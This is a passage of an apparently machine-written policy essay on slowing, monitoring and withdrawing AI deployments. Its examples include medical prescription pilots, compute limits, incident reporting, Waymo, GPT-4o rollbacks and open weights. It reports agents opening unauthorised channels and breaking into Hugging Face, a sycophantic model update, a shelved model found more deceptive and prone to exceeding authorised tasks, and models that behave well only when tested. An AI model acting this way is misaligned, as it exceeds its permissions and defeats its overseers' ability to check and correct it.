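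But agreement can be hard to define. Another company, Doctronic, has been using AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions in Utah since January 2026. In the first five months, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. A second physician then reviewed each disputed case, which raised the share of recommendations approved by at least one physician to 97%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Neither figure would pass Legion's test, and adding a third reviewer could raise the second figure without any change in the AI.

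The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that in pilots like these, human review becomes occasional just as the AI starts to act alone. Suppose an app issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and a physician checks a sample of 20. Each mistake has a 2% chance of being checked, so on average fifty patients would get the wrong treatment before the physician saw a mistake. But if physicians had to approve every prescription forever, patients who can't easily see a doctor would lose much of the benefit. Checking a larger share of prescriptions for riskier drugs is a reasonable compromise.

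Regulators may also side with the companies they supervise. Utah's AI office must both "foster innovation" and protect the public. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot, complaining that the board had heard about the agreement only afterwards. The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it fell short of safety benchmarks.

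Utah has kept some protection against its own mistakes. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Office of AI Policy, 2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm. The state also publishes progress reports. After about three months, the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits.

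A company that dislikes one state's conditions can look for a state with easier ones. Federal law limits this, because states can't waive it. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's app might count as a medical device, which could need federal permission.

### Why a company might choose a pilot

Companies sometimes have their own reasons to go slowly. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a company that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot, or wait a year. Suppose a system brings in 1 this year and costs 1 to install. Once installed, it captures only 20% of any later improvement in AI, because upgrading it would mean rebuilding much of it. A pilot costs 0.3 and teaches the company enough to get 20% more from whatever it installs next year. If next year's AI is worth M, the choices are worth:

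- **Install now:** 1 − 1 + 1 + 0.2 × (M − 1)
- **Pilot:** 1.2 × M − 1 − 0.3
- **Wait:** M − 1

| | AI becomes twice as good | AI becomes four times as good |
|---|---|---|
| Install now, hard to upgrade | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Install now, easy to upgrade | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Pilot | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Wait | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Faster progress makes a pilot the better choice, unless the system is easy to upgrade. A system that is easy to upgrade is usually easy to replace too, so either a pilot or an easily upgraded system would help keep AI correctable.

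However, the model leaves out competitors and harm to outsiders. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that fear of falling behind is already pushing companies to adopt AI before they can control it. A company that expects to lose customers to competitors during a pilot may skip it.

### Why training compute is a poor speedometer

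Other proposals would slow the developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own development entirely, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). The economic theory of adaptive speed limits doesn't cover what regulators should measure. Lawmakers have often chosen training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's 2025 safety law, for example, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations.

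In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. According to the Chinese news report 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), McCandlish added that outsiders had often overestimated the figure. A company can therefore release one of the world's most capable models without crossing California's 10^26 threshold, although the law may still cover the company because of its larger models.

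Measuring only compute misses much of the progress in AI because developers keep learning to do more with the same amount. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If those gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute to get the same result as in 2019. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the exact figure may not apply at commercial scale.

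International agreements that would monitor only the largest computing centres could miss dangerous models trained elsewhere. In *backslashN's Shortform*, the forum user backslashN (2026) worries that developers may soon be able to train such models on unmonitored computers, if they can't already. Compute still has some value as a measure, because inspectors can count chips more easily than ideas.

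OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Each company would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The recent acceleration does show up in loss, which has fallen about seven times faster on OpenAI's test data since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025 (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). But Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss reflects only the first stage of training. A developer could stay within the limit and still make a model much more capable in the second stage, when it learns to solve problems and write code.

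*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) instead proposes limiting what companies use their compute for. In its example, a company reduces the share of its compute used for research into more capable models from 66% to 20%, and uses 51% to serve customers. People could keep using today's AI while the next models came more slowly. Companies might disguise research as something else, though Dean and Larsen estimate that strong audits could keep the error to about 6%. Audits would not help with companies in countries that did not take part.

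### Reporting accidents and near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. In 1976 American officials set up a confidential system for reporting such near misses to NASA, and pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

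AI developers in California must now report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The deadline is counted from when the company discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents first opened unauthorised channels in May 2026. Torreggiani and colleagues point out that the company did not notice until mid-July, after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in. METR's investigation was quick, but it started about three months after the agents first opened those channels.

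Outside evaluators working inside a company might notice problems sooner. Anthropic plans to give several organisations this kind of access. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it has also begun publishing measures of how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents.

Giving outside assessors access to a company's evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will learn much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published report. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the removal means outsiders have to trust METR's conclusions. A government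 agency with a duty of secrecy could at least check the evidence.

Data from statistical agencies matter more than incident reports for tracking harms to workers. Countries that already collect payroll taxes every month could produce wage records like Denmark's fairly cheaply if they also asked employers about their use of AI.

### Triggers, expiry dates and faster officials

A law can specify a response in advance, so nobody has to vote on it when harm occurs. Since 1970, American workers have been able to claim extra weeks of unemployment benefits when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level. A similar rule could release money for retraining when employment in an occupation falls quickly.

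Choosing the trigger is difficult. Congress has repeatedly had to add temporary benefits in recessions, partly because the 1970 rule was triggered too late or in too few states. A trigger for AI would be even harder to choose because economists can't agree on how many jobs AI has affected. It would be simpler to help workers in any shrinking occupation, whatever the cause.

An expiry date means officials must decide to continue a deployment, rather than decide to stop it. Nolla's permission ends after twelve months unless the state extends it, so officials don't have to prove harm to stop the pilot. Without an expiry date, a rule can outlast the conditions it was written for, as Sweden's computer permits did.

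Legislators can renew an expiring law without examining it closely. In 2001 Congress put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Each renewal also gives companies another chance to lobby. Expiry dates work better when the law requires officials to publish specific evidence before renewal and gives them enough time to collect it.

Public institutions could work faster by using AI to sort complaints, compare incident reports and summarise evidence. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. The next month, employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but officials still need time to check anything that could affect people's safety.

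AI also helps the people who send work to these institutions. If a regulator can read twice as many submissions but companies send three times as many, the queue gets longer. Faster reading also won't resolve disagreement, which causes much of the delay in lawmaking, including during the 39 months the European Union spent on its AI Act.

### Withdrawing a car and a chatbot

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. The company then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, according to Fortune.

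Waymo could stop part of its service quickly because passengers had other ways to travel. Its cars also kept working on city streets, where they were giving more than half a million rides a week. A regulator is more likely to act early if it can withdraw the dangerous part of a service and leave the rest running.

A pause may do harm if what replaces the AI system is worse. Waymo calculates that, over 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that were also true on freeways, the pause would put some passengers in greater danger. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of those miles were on ordinary streets. A good safety record there is weak evidence of how a car will behave at a freeway construction site.

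Recalls are often less drastic for driverless cars than for ordinary ones because the manufacturer can update the software remotely, but it still needs an update that works. Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls by 30 November, one of them without a fix. A year earlier, the company had updated its cars to stop them illegally passing school buses in Austin, Texas, but the school district reported more violations afterwards.

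OpenAI withdrew versions of its GPT-4o model twice in 2025, with very different results. An update that April made the model flatter users and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days after finishing the release. It later admitted that some expert testers had thought the new version seemed slightly off, but it had released the update because other tests looked good. Few people missed the flattering version, since they had used it for only a few days and got a familiar one back.

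In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users objected. Some had built their work around the older model, and others described losing a friend. Within about a day, OpenAI promised to restore it for paying customers. OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day.

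Both withdrawals were technically easy. They differed in entrenchment, which had built up in little more than a year because people had become attached to a particular model. OpenAI did not make the August withdrawal in response to a safety problem, and it might have held firm if it had. Companies could still make later withdrawals easier by giving notice, letting people export their work and not encouraging them to treat a product as a companion.

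### Keeping people able to take over

An AI system is much harder to withdraw if nobody can do the work without it. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, these doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences between patients may explain part of the fall.

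Hospitals could have doctors practise by doing some examinations without AI, much as airline pilots practise for engine failures. But pilots do this in simulators, while a real patient examined without AI might have benefited from it. Doctors could practise on simulated cases instead, though these cost money and may not be very realistic.

Fallback systems also look wasteful until someone needs them. A company that keeps trained staff and paper procedures in reserve has higher costs than a rival that doesn't. Regulators therefore need to require fallback systems at every hospital and power company, and to test them occasionally by switching the AI off. The requirement would not be worth the trouble for low-stakes uses, such as an app that recommends films.

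Displaced workers need new work, and retraining has a mixed record of helping them find it. In a large American experiment, researchers at Mathematica randomly varied the help that job seekers received in 28 areas. Access to money for training did not raise earnings over the first 30 months, compared with job-search help and counselling alone. Many people in the comparison group found training elsewhere, which makes the result less discouraging for retraining.

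The economist Benjamin Hyman found larger gains from aid to Americans who had lost jobs to imports. He compared workers whose applications went to lenient officials with workers whose applications went to strict ones. Those who got retraining and extended benefits earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though their yearly advantage had mostly disappeared by the end.

Programmes that train people for particular jobs with local employers get the best results. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed several of these in 2022 and found that earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. Most participants were low-paid workers whom the programmes had selected for motivation and basic skills, so a 55-year-old accountant might not do as well. Programmes that depend on close ties with employers are also hard to expand quickly.

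Governments would do better to build up such programmes before large job losses than to promise places afterwards. They should also expect that some older workers will not benefit, and pay for earlier retirement or top up lower wages for them instead.

### When withdrawal comes too late

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand. CrowdStrike noticed, decided and acted faster than any legislature could, but still too late to prevent the crashes. Sending the update to a few thousand computers first would have prevented most of the damage.

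Downloadable models are even harder to correct. A company that runs a model on its own computers can change it or switch it off for everyone. If the company publishes the weights, the numbers produced by training, anyone can keep a copy. Stanford researchers found images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The company Runway later removed the model from its Hugging Face page, in August 2024, but people had already downloaded it millions of times and copies remained online.

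Publishing weights also has benefits. Researchers can examine the model, hospitals can keep patients' records on their own computers, and users can keep the model even if its developer withdraws it. A developer could get many of these benefits at lower risk by first offering the model as a hosted service, then publishing the weights after several months without serious trouble. The delay only helps if rivals don't publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

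The safest time to stop a dangerous model is before anyone outside the company can use it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers lost little by waiting.

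A company that was losing money or customers might have chosen differently. Tests can also miss problems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a model could behave well only while its developers are checking. Stopping a public release would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal evaluation. Developers also need to isolate models from the internet during dangerous tests and check that the isolation works.

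Harms that build up slowly, such as fewer entry-level jobs, rarely justify stopping a model's release. Better employment data, automatic benefits, retraining and expiring permissions suit these harms well, because officials can adjust each measure as they learn more. When a harm would be irreversible, testing, small trials and hosted access are worthwhile even if most alarms turn out to be false.

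Some harms will get past all of these checks, so it also helps to protect the likely targets. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its orders and refuse to make a dangerous virus, whichever AI model helped design it and even if no one can withdraw that model anymore. This works only if its competitors refuse too, which is a good reason to make screening compulsory.
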